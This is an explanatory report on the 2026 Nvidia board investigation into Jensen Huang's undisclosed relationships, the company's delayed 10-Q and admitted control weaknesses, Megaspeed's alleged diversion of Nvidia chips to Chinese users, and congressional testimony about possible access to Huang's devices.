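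That went further than the first memo, which had described the matter as a betrayal of his family and a failure to deserve colleagues' trust. The newspaper's summary, which says he violated the code "for having extramarital affairs", is slightly imprecise. The rule Nvidia has described concerns conflicts of interest, and would also have required two single people in the same positions to report their relationship.

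A relationship between a chief executive and an employee who reports to them creates a conflict of interest, because the executive influences the employee's pay, assignments and promotion. If the employee does well, colleagues may suspect favouritism, and if the relationship ends badly, the employee may fear for their job. It is also hard to be sure that someone freely agreed to a relationship with a person who could dismiss them. Disclosure would let the board move the employee to another manager or take decisions about their pay away from the executive.

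This alleged relationship has no reported connection to China. Even if officials withdrew every allegation about Alice Huang, the claim that Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a subordinate would remain.

Other boards have dismissed chief executives on similar grounds. McDonald's fired Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, then recovered more than $100 million from him after accusing him of lying about other relationships with employees. The Straits Times argues that boards in such cases usually act because the executive broke a policy or hid something from directors, and much less because of the infidelity. The McDonald's case also shows why a board that learns of one relationship needs to ask about others.

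### The late-filing notice of 4 December

US listed companies publish a detailed report, called a Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. Nvidia normally files this report on the day it announces its results, but it did not do so on 17 November, when it announced results for the quarter ending 25 October. The report was due by 4 December, 40 days after the quarter ended. Late that afternoon, Nvidia gave notice of the delay on a Form NT 10-Q. The rules gave it five more days, until 9 December (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Misses 10-Q Deadline*).

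Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The decision to delay seems to have come late. On 1 December the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that she still expected to file on time, though the company had "a little bit more" work to do on its description of risks. Three days later she signed the notice of the delay, according to Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026).

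Between those dates, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, and Nvidia's management discussed its controls with the board's audit committee. Nvidia stated in the notice that it was re-examining its disclosures in light of that week's congressional hearings, which had included testimony from its general counsel, Tim Teter. Huang's testimony may have helped cause the delay, since a company cannot safely publish risk disclosures that omit what its chief executive has just said under oath.

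#### The weaknesses it admits

Internal control over financial reporting is the set of procedures that keeps a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment or checking recorded sales against deliveries. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough to create a reasonable possibility that these procedures will miss a significant error. A company can have a material weakness for years without such an error occurring, but it should not tell investors that its controls work.

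The notice describes three problems, all of them about information that did not reach the people who needed it.

The most widely quoted weakness concerns Nvidia's leaders. According to the notice, as quoted by Bomey (2026) in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, the company's most senior managers set the wrong "tone at the top" and kept quiet about relationships that its policy obliged them to disclose. Auditors use "tone at the top" to mean whether a company's leaders follow its rules and make clear that others must. Most controls depend on it. For example, a rule that two people must approve a payment is useless if the second person is afraid to refuse the chief executive.

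Nvidia also lacked a reliable way to get relationships considered for public disclosure, according to the notice as described in *Nvidia shares fall 6 percent after internal control weaknesses* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. Senior staff had not reported certain relationships early enough for the company's Disclosure Committee, which decides what investors need to be told, to judge whether they belonged in a public filing.

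The last problem involves Ajay Puri, a former executive who ran Nvidia's worldwide sales operations. Some employees had made reports involving him through the Speak Up Hotline, Nvidia's internal service for raising concerns. The outcomes of those reports did not reach the appropriate people, and Nvidia's policy did not specify when staff had to escalate such matters, even if they concerned an executive officer or the company's accounts. The word "outcomes" suggests that somebody had looked into the reports and reached a result.

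The board is investigating Puri's relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Puri had been at Nvidia for two decades and announced his retirement in June 2026. The potential conflict resembles the one in the sales manager example but is far larger. Super Micro told Fortune that the employee did not manage its overall relationship with Nvidia, buy Nvidia's processors or control which Super Micro customers received them. If that is right, she had less opportunity to benefit from the relationship than her seniority implies, but Puri may still have needed to report it.

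#### The January assessment and the auditor's opinion

Every year, the management of a large US company must assess whether its financial controls work, and its auditor must give a separate opinion on them. Nvidia's management concluded that its controls were effective as of 25 January 2026, the end of its financial year, and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), agreed. After the talks with the audit committee on 3 December, Nvidia told investors to stop relying on management's assessment, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026). PwC's opinion on the controls was no longer reliable either.

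The withdrawal implies that Nvidia believes the weaknesses already existed in January. If they had appeared only in the autumn, the company could have disclosed them in its new report and left the old assessment alone. This fits the known dates, since Huang's relationship with Alice Huang began before January and he had not reported it.

PwC also gives a separate opinion on the accounts themselves, and Nvidia did not withdraw those accounts. The company said that the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in its published financial statements, though its procedures for catching mistakes had been worse than it had claimed. That finding could change, because Nvidia had not finished investigating. The notice also said that the company was re-examining some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, including any effect on its accounts.

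Under US rules, a company's management cannot call its internal control over financial reporting effective if a material weakness remains at the end of the financial year. Nvidia's year ends in January. A company can write a new policy quickly, but it needs time to show that people follow it. US law also requires the chief executive to certify each quarterly report.

### Can a private relationship be a financial-control failure?

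It can, if the relationship involves someone whose decisions or assurances affect the accounts and the company's accountants do not know about it. A chief executive's affair with a customer could easily qualify, while an affair between two engineers in different departments almost never would.

Suppose a chief executive sells $100 million of servers to a company run by his secret partner and privately promises to take back any it cannot use. The finance department, unaware of the promise, records $100 million of revenue, which is probably too high because some servers may be returned. Auditors look for side promises like this, and they look harder when buyer and seller have a personal tie, but someone has to tell them about the tie. Nobody has publicly accused Huang of making such a promise to Megaspeed.

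US accounting rules require companies to disclose significant dealings with "related parties", even if every sale was genuine. An executive's close family counts automatically. A lover does not, but the rules also cover a buyer or seller with enough influence over the other side to stop it from fully pursuing its own interests. An executive's influence over a company does not by itself mean that the executive's partner has any.

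A third reason is that auditors depend on the chief executive's word. They cannot check everything, so they ask him to confirm in writing that he has told them about related parties and any suspected fraud. Once they learn that he has withheld one thing that company policy required him to report, they have to ask how far they can rely on his other assurances.

The case against calling this a financial-control failure is stronger than it may look. Nvidia has found no incorrect figures. Megaspeed's $2 billion of purchases was also small relative to Nvidia's total sales, so a mistake about some of those orders might not have changed an investor's view of the company. And a control that relies on self-reporting cannot catch someone who decides to keep quiet. On this view, Nvidia had a sound rule and its chief executive broke it, which is misconduct and should not count against the company's procedures.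 A sceptic could add that PwC and Nvidia's lawyers had good reason to be strict in December, since they would look foolish if they excused a weakness and investigators then found something worse.

Neither the lack of an error nor the size of the Megaspeed sales decides the matter. The test is what the controls could have missed. Under SEC guidance from 1999, even a small misstatement can be significant, for example if it hides an unlawful transaction, and US authorities suspect Megaspeed of breaking export rules.

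The argument about self-reporting is stronger, but it applies only to Huang. In the hotline case, employees did speak up about Puri, but Nvidia, by its own account, had no clear rule for getting the results to the right people, which is a flaw in the company's procedures even by the sceptic's definition.

The label therefore fits some of the relationships better than others. It fits Puri's case best, since he ran sales, the other person worked for a customer, and a warning system existed but failed. It fits Huang's relationship with Alice Huang fairly well because of her company's orders. His relationship with a subordinate is a serious breach of policy, but it is less closely connected to the accounts and is relevant to them mostly as evidence of his willingness to follow the rules.

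### What the board has yet to decide

The investigation began with one relationship and now covers two executives, several employees and the company's compliance with export controls. The 4 December notice gives the fullest public description of its scope.

| Subject | Already admitted or reported | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Alice Huang | Huang confirmed the relationship and said he had not disclosed it to the board | Whether it broke US law, the code of conduct or the conflict-of-interest policy |
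| Huang and Nvidia employees | Gerut reports an affair with a direct report, and Huang told staff he had violated the code | Whether his relationships with employees broke company policies |
| Puri and a former Super Micro sales leader | Nvidia says reports about him did not reach the right people | Whether the relationship broke the law or company policy |
| Export controls | Nvidia is re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan | Whether anyone broke the rules, and whether the accounts need to change |

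Huang has told employees that he broke company policy, but the board is still asking whether he did. The notice goes almost as far as Huang, saying that senior management failed to report relationships "as required". His admission does not establish how many relationships there were, when each began, or whether any of them affected a decision about chips, pay or promotion. Those facts would help show whether he misused his position or only hid something embarrassing. Whether he broke the law is a separate question, because breaking an employer's code is not in itself a crime.

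On 23 November, just over two weeks into the investigation, Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated Huang with immediate effect, without waiting for the answers. Kim's team therefore has to question the man who runs the company, and any employee who gives evidence about him does so while working for him.

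## Megaspeed and the question of chips reaching China

Megaspeed very probably let Chinese companies use advanced Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. US officials suspect that it also sent chips to China, but nobody has published proof. The difference matters because US law forbade unlicensed shipments to China from 2024 through 2026, but mostly did not restrict remote use until November 2026.

Many accounts of Megaspeed confuse these two activities with each other and with a third possibility, that Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese owner and should not have received the chips without a licence, wherever it kept them.

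### Smuggling, hidden owners and offshore rental

| Arrangement | US law from 2024 to 2026 | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip diversion into China | Illegal without a licence | Machines missing from a data centre, onward shipping papers, or matching serial numbers in China |
| Sale to a company with a hidden Chinese owner | Illegal without a licence, even for delivery outside China | Records of who really controls the buyer |
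| Offshore rental to a Chinese company | Mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when supplying chips for large-scale rental began to require a licence | Contracts, payments and network logs |

Rental was only "mostly" legal because of 2023 rules meant to stop companies from acquiring restricted chips on behalf of Chinese firms. For example, a Malaysian operator could generally buy 1,000 servers, then look for customers and rent to a Chinese one. But if the Chinese company picked the servers, paid before they arrived and reserved all of their capacity for years, a regulator could reasonably argue that the operator had bought them for its customer, even though it still owned them on paper.

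The two routes also differ in what Washington can do afterwards. It can press an operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer, but it cannot easily recover a server from Shanghai. Cutting off the customer has limited value, though, once it has downloaded the AI model it trained.

### One shipment, step by step

On 27 June 2024, the Californian server maker Aivres Systems flew $25.4 million worth of servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The importer was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The New York Times published the import record in its October 2025 investigation. The servers contained H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China but could no longer freely sell there after the US tightened its rules in late 2023.

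Nvidia first sold the chips within the United States to Aivres, the American arm of Inspur. The US government had put Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on its Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. Foreign companies on the list need a US licence to receive controlled goods, so Nvidia could not sell to Inspur without one. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy freely because it was based in California and recorded its sales as a US company. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* calls this a loophole. Aivres would have breached the controls at this stage by passing chips to Inspur. Nvidia was well placed to notice, since it could ask Aivres where each batch had gone.

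Aivres then exported the finished servers. The main legal risk was that Speedmatrix might have a Chinese parent, in which case the export needed a licence. Aivres and Nvidia could both have checked this. Reporters traced Speedmatrix's address on the shipping records to a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. That is an odd address for the buyer of $25 million of servers, although many companies register at an address where they do no work.

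If the servers then went to Sedenak Tech Park, a group of data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that Megaspeed used, someone could have kept them in their crates and sent them on to China. When an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited in September 2024, Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. This worried US officials because some smugglers keep hardware on site until an inspector has seen it, then ship it elsewhere. But a data centre may also store servers while it waits for power and cooling. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to record the serial numbers and come back later. Malaysian customs might also have caught a shipment, but Malaysia did not announce that it would require permits for all exports and transfers of Nvidia chips until July 2025.

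Finally, someone switches the servers on and a customer in China logs in. An inspector visiting at this point would find every machine in place, but only the operator, the customer and anyone able to read their contracts or monitor the network would know who was using them. Physical inspections are therefore good at detecting missing servers but almost useless for detecting rental or hidden ownership.

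### Who owns Megaspeed?

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split off its Singapore operation in 2023. Before joining Megaspeed, Alice Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. According to the New York Times, Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, so their legality depends partly on whether the split was real.

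On paper, Megaspeed had no Chinese owner. Corporate records show that a shell company owns Megaspeed and that Megaspeed's Singaporean director owns the shell. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company headquartered outside China owned and operated Megaspeed, "with no China shareholders".

Reporters who visited found reasons to doubt that this account was complete. The shell company's address was that of an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach the owner. Business records and his social media account placed him in Shanghai. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office said that most of the directors were based in China and seldom visited, and that most of the clients were Chinese. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Megaspeed raised "many red flags".

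None of this proves that a Chinese company secretly owned Megaspeed, but the US rule has a second test, the location of the buyer's headquarters. If the people who made Megaspeed's decisions worked in Shanghai, prosecutors could argue that its real headquarters was there, even if a Singaporean owned every share. That may be easier to prove than hidden ownership, because emails and travel records show where people work.

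Job adverts from a company in China that used Megaspeed's branding are weaker evidence. According to an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the company advertised jobs near a Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia chips. If the company was connected to Megaspeed, the adverts could mean that smuggled chips were in Shanghai, or that engineers there were running servers in Malaysia remotely.

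### Two billion dollars or thirteen?

The New York Times investigation's $2 billion figure for Megaspeed is the approximate value of hardware that trade records show arriving in Malaysia. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, most of them from Aivres. The first $1 billion worth arrived in about three months and the second in about nine. That was a very large amount for a new company but less than 2% of Nvidia's business, which included about $115 billion in data centre sales in a year.

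MEXC says Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a Biden-era permit system for South-East Asia was due to begin. This cannot be true of the $2 billion, since about half of that had arrived by the autumn of 2024. It could be true if Megaspeed bought much more than those records show. Either way, buying before a new rule takes effect is legal.

The larger figure, $13.3 billion, is the value of recorded contracts Reuters found for Nvidia hardware subject to US export controls on China. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering equipment orders, customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans. Its report of 1 December 2026 appears in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.

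The $13.3 billion total is the value of deals Megaspeed approved, and some may never have gone ahead. It may also count some machines twice, once when Megaspeed ordered them from a supplier and again when a customer paid a deposit on them. The total therefore does not establish how much hardware Megaspeed received. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

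The records show how ambitious Megaspeed was. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one entry is an $804 million order for servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, placed with an Inspur-linked supplier. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell line, which Nvidia could not sell to China even under the looser rules of 2026.

### Alibaba's money

In October 2025, the New York Times could not establish where Megaspeed got the money for its purchases. Much of it now appears to have come from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, through a Singapore subsidiary called Apex Enterprise Solutions.

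The Reuters documents record a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. That is far more than an ordinary server costs and closer to the price of a full rack, which holds 72 chips in Nvidia's main Blackwell design. If all 1,055 systems were racks of that kind, the two deals covered roughly 76,000 chips.

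Both entries amended an existing agreement under which Megaspeed would supply computing power. Apex was therefore renting the chips in data centres abroad. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an earlier New York Times report tracing how Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. The same report said that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba called the claims "groundless". The connection is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the military used Megaspeed's chips, because a company can help found a laboratory without giving it access to every computer the company rents.

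Corporate records show that the financial relationship began before the first big shipments. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that in an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. Aivres exported the $25.4 million of servers nine days later. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

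In May 2026, Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claims deserved suspicion, but the Reuters documents have since made its central claims much more plausible.

How the deals were financed could decide whether they were legal. Megaspeed can argue that customers often pay in advance for scarce computing power, and that a customer who pays billions up front will want collateral. Prosecutors can reply that Alibaba supplied the money, reserved specific machines and had a claim on equipment if the deal failed, which makes Megaspeed look like Alibaba's purchasing agent. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had claimed controlled servers as collateral, Apex would probably have needed a US licence because of its Chinese parent, even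 if the servers never left Malaysia.

Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. That could be true even if the rental deals turn out to have been illegal.

### What Nvidia checked

Nvidia told the New York Times in October 2025 that it had visited Megaspeed's sites several times. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, said that employees who visited that week had found "no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". But Megaspeed had received about $2 billion of hardware, so "small" understated its size.

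Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, later told Congress under oath that he had ordered a block on sales to Megaspeed in October 2025 because an Nvidia team could not complete a physical check at a Malaysian site, according to *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). The team had learned that Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left where it was.

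Rizzo and Teter may have been describing different visits. If they meant the same one, Nvidia told the public that it had found no evidence of diversion but did not say that it had been unable to finish checking.

The US government gives an earlier date for the block. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department in November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) put Nvidia's "no sell" decision in June 2025. Teter told lawmakers that he could not recall a block in June. Perhaps Nvidia informally held orders in June and formally blocked them in October, or perhaps one account is wrong. Trade records show that Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced chips by late July, which fits the June date better. When the New York Times asked about this in October 2025, Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why, a major omission if Nvidia had been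 refusing to sell to it since June.

The date also matters for Jensen Huang's conflict of interest. In June, Nvidia would have been cutting off a company that Alice Huang ran, but by October she had left it.

Either date looks late, because US officials told Nvidia about their concerns after the September 2024 visit, according to three people familiar with the inspection who spoke to the New York Times. Teter testified that US authorities asked in late 2024 for records relating to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Shipments then continued for at least another six months. Nvidia had no legal duty to drop a customer merely because the government had asked about it, and doing so suddenly might have alerted a suspect. But it had good reason to look much more closely at Megaspeed, especially at who owned it and who was paying.

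Nvidia does not ship directly to customers who buy through an assembler, so a block on such a customer works only if Aivres and other assemblers respect it. In December 2026, Nvidia told Reuters that it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it. Washington had blacklisted Aivres's parent more than three years earlier.

Megaspeed cites the same inspections in its defence. It issued a statement on 23 December 2025, after Bloomberg published an investigation that, according to Tom's Hardware, found gaps between the data centre capacity Megaspeed declared and the hardware it imported. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and confirmed there was "no evidence of any violations".

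Malaysia's ministry said at one point that it had no clear evidence of violations, according to MEXC. But the Commerce Department has never publicly cleared Megaspeed, and Teter's testimony indicates that at least one of Nvidia's checks was incomplete. Nvidia said in November 2026 that claims of diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year", which goes well beyond the evidence. Its inspectors may have found no missing servers at accessible sites, but that would not debunk claims about servers they could not check.

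### The investigations

#### The Commerce Department's inquiry

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of all direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

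What happened next is disputed. On 9 November 2026, Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett of the New York Times reported that the department had halted its work after Teter contacted the agents. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to approach them about the case. It adds that the agents refused a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied by telling the agents to handle the case strictly by the book.

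Some officials still thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause, and the case moved to Justice.

It is normal for a company's lawyer to contact investigators who have asked for its records. Teter's reference to the agents' superior is more troubling, because they could have taken it as pressure even if he meant only to explain how he had got in touch. But the newspaper's account does not show that Kessler tried to stop the investigation, and his reported reply suggests that he did not. A pause can also protect a criminal case, since a defence lawyer may exploit any irregularity in how agents gathered evidence.

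The two departments issued their joint statement a week later to correct what they called inaccurate information. They presented the transfer as the next step after the June 2025 inspection, with the Justice Department taking the lead on possible crimes. In the Taiwanese news report *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, 吳 (2026) reads the statement as a rebuttal of claims that the case had stalled. In both versions, Commerce gave up the lead. Both could also be right about why, since Justice may have wanted the case anyway and acted sooner because of Teter's emails.

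Nvidia told Reuters in December that it was cooperating with congressional investigations, had answered Washington's request for documents about Megaspeed, and had a policy of complying with export controls. That response does not explain why Teter mentioned Kessler.

#### The criminal case and the blacklist

The Justice Department's investigation was still open in late November 2026. Another Taiwanese report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), says the joint statement announced no charges and gave no number or value for the chips involved. The statement did say that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars of semiconductors. Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, and again denied breaking the law.

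Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings in the case as of 1 December.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other firms to the Entity List on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

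US agencies listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are, or will become, involved in diversion. The rule contains no finding that diversion occurred. Officials can list a company on evidence that would not convince a jury, because the aim is to prevent future harm. The listing shows that the agencies took the risk seriously enough to cut off a major buyer, though Nvidia had already blocked that buyer for more than a year.

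#### Singapore's inquiry

Singapore has instead investigated whether anyone deceived the companies that supplied the servers. In February 2025, police arrested nine people connected with companies other than Megaspeed over misleading claims about where servers would end up. In Megaspeed's case, China Money Network describes an investigation into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that police ended their inquiry into Alice Huang's own declarations without enough evidence of an offence, but that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing on 24 November 2026.

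Fraud against a supplier and a breach of US export rules are separate questions. If Megaspeed told Aivres the truth about its Chinese customers, it may not have committed fraud under Singapore law, but the purchases could still have broken the US rules. It may also have committed fraud without sending any chips to China, if it lied about which Malaysian building would house the servers.

### What Teter and Huang told Congress

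Lawmakers questioned Huang on 1 December 2026 and Teter the next day, both under oath. Huang repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and checking customers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had received, what checks Nvidia had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company. He had thought Megaspeed had "good operations".

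The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and clearly meant it to embarrass him. A chief executive with thousands of customers could honestly forget the details of one that brought in less than 2% of sales. It is harder to understand why he had not learned them by December, after he had already lost his job once over Megaspeed and had weeks to prepare.

Jensen Huang's account of the sales block conflicts with Teter's. Teter testified that he had told Huang "right away" and said, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Huang had told the same lawmakers that he learned of it "quite a bit later, in fact", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026).

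Both men were recalling a conversation from more than a year earlier, and each had a reason to prefer his own version. Teter's version makes his compliance work look prompt and gives his boss a share of the responsibility. Huang's version makes him look less involved in a decision about a company that his lover had run. An email or calendar entry from 2025 could show who is right. If Teter is right, Huang approved a decision in which he had an undisclosed personal interest, though the option he approved went against Megaspeed.

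The Republican chairmen of the two House committees have made a further claim that could prove more damaging. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they say that Nvidia engaged with the US government after Alice Huang asked for information about Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed, and they question whether Jensen Huang had the company take "improper actions" for her. Singapore's police had held her passport since June 2025, and Teter emailed the Commerce agents that August. Her request may have led to those emails, but the chairmen do not say so in their statement. Nvidia could also have had its own reasons to ask about an investigation into a large customer. The contact would be improper if Nvidia used its access to help her because of her relationship with its chief executive.

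Teter's testimony also showed how little Nvidia checked on chips it was allowed to sell to China. At Kessler's request, he had helped work out the security terms for H200 licences and collected comments from Chinese buyers, including Alibaba. According to Evans, Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China to confirm where the H200s had gone and had started none himself. He could not remember whether the licences required any. Nvidia shipped relatively few H200s before it stopped, but the arrangement would have depended heavily on what the buyers chose to report.

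In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although US officials had already raised concerns about Megaspeed with Nvidia after the September 2024 inspection. In his House interview he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, but he declined to say whether he stood by his earlier statement. He also accepted the need to combat smuggling, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

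He went further before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, conceding that smugglers had likely moved Nvidia's chips and blaming a supply chain too complicated to track, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* (2026). The concession was about Nvidia's chips in general, so it is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted any.

His explanation is partly fair. Nvidia sold the chips in the June 2024 shipment to one company, which built them into servers and sold them to another, and Nvidia controlled none of the later steps. But reporters used a commercial trade database to trace those servers from California to a named importer in Malaysia, and visited its address. Nvidia could have done the same, and could also have refused to supply Aivres until it got answers. Following the servers beyond Malaysia is much harder, and neither Nvidia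 nor the reporters have publicly shown where all of them are.

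## Were secrets exposed?

Jensen Huang has said under oath that Alice Huang had at least one chance to reach his phone or computer while he was not watching. Nobody has shown publicly that she used that chance, or that any secret passed from him to China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). US officials say she gathered information for China, but they have not said what it was or where she got it. She ran a company that bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware, so she knew a good deal that did not come from him.

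### What there was to take

Huang could have exposed classified information because he held a security clearance from the Energy Department, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Nvidia's chips run supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons tests. A foreign service would most want the simulation programs and their results, which a chip supplier has little reason to see. But a supplier might learn how big a machine a laboratory needs and which calculations it must do quickly, and a good analyst could infer something about the weapons work from that. No public account describes any classified information that Huang saw.

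Jensen Huang certainly knew Nvidia's secrets, such as unreleased products, prices, which customers would get scarce chips, and what US officials were telling the company about export rules. If Chinese planners had known in 2024 what Nvidia would sell in 2026, they could have told Huawei what it had to beat. They could not have copied a chip from his phone, because engineers keep the enormous design files on company servers and Chinese chipmakers cannot yet match the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's best products. Saved passwords might have been more useful than any document on the phone, because they could let an intruder into the network that holds those files.

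A secret affair can expose someone to blackmail even if no documents are leaked. Anyone who knows about it can threaten to tell the person's family, employer or a newspaper. That threat loses most of its force once the affair is public.

A foreign intelligence service might also gain from favours given willingly. After Singapore authorities questioned Alice Huang, she contacted Jensen Huang. He told lawmakers that he then spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and understood that Teter had asked the Commerce Department what had happened, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia CEO says suspected Chinese spy was able to reach his devices*. The newspaper notes that the transcript does not show the department intervening in Singapore's inquiry. It is also unclear whether Alice Huang got an answer. But the department was investigating her company at the time, and information about the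 investigation would have been valuable to her whether or not she worked for the MSS.

### The House transcript

Most of the public evidence on lost secrets comes from Huang's transcribed interview of 1 December. Senior members of both parties from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House select committee on China questioned him under oath behind closed doors. The committees released a redacted 253-page transcript three days later. The interview lasted nearly 12 hours according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026), but nearly 11 according to Stanciuc's *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say* (2026).

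The Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", or slightly more than one a page. They accused Huang of "willful blindness", and one questioner asked him whether he had a memory disorder.

The number of times Huang said he did not know or could not recall is weak evidence of dishonesty. Lawyers tell witnesses not to guess under oath, since a wrong guess can later look like a lie. The subjects he could not recall matter more. Moolenaar asked whether he had been unaware that the MSS was interested in Nvidia's technology, and Huang replied "Not that I recall, sir", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). He was also unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

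Either Jensen Huang misled Congress with those answers, or he had no particular reason to guard his phone in Shanghai, even though he ran the company whose technology China probably wanted most.

Some of his other answers are more useful because they hurt him. A witness has an obvious reason to deny putting company information at risk, and little reason to make up a time when he did.

### The phone and the computer

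Lawmakers asked whether Alice Huang had ever had unmonitored access to his devices. "I do not believe so," he said, according to NPR. They then asked, did he ever "fall asleep in a room or step out of a room" where his devices were and she could get in? He answered yes, the Associated Press reports, and said he believed it had happened in Shanghai in 2024.

Some retellings say Huang was asleep, but the question mentioned both sleeping and stepping out, and he did not say which happened. The difference could matter because a three-minute absence would have given her time to photograph an unlocked screen, while six hours of sleep would have given someone time to take the phone away, work on it and bring it back.

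His two answers can both be honest. Many people would take "unmonitored access" to mean that someone had used their phone, but the second question asked only whether she could have reached it. The second answer is more informative because he had to think of an actual occasion.

There may have been other occasions. Huang testified to intimate meetings with her in Beijing as well as Shanghai, and told senators that the relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. If he has both dates right, the Shanghai occasion fell near the start of the relationship.

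The committee's Republican staff published two descriptions of this testimony, and the first overstated it. On the evening of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that "at least once" she had unmonitored access to devices holding "sensitive" business information. The committee's later statement, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), says only that she "could have had access", which fits Huang's testimony. A person left alone in a room with a phone does have access to it in one sense, but most readers of the first description would assume that she had used it.

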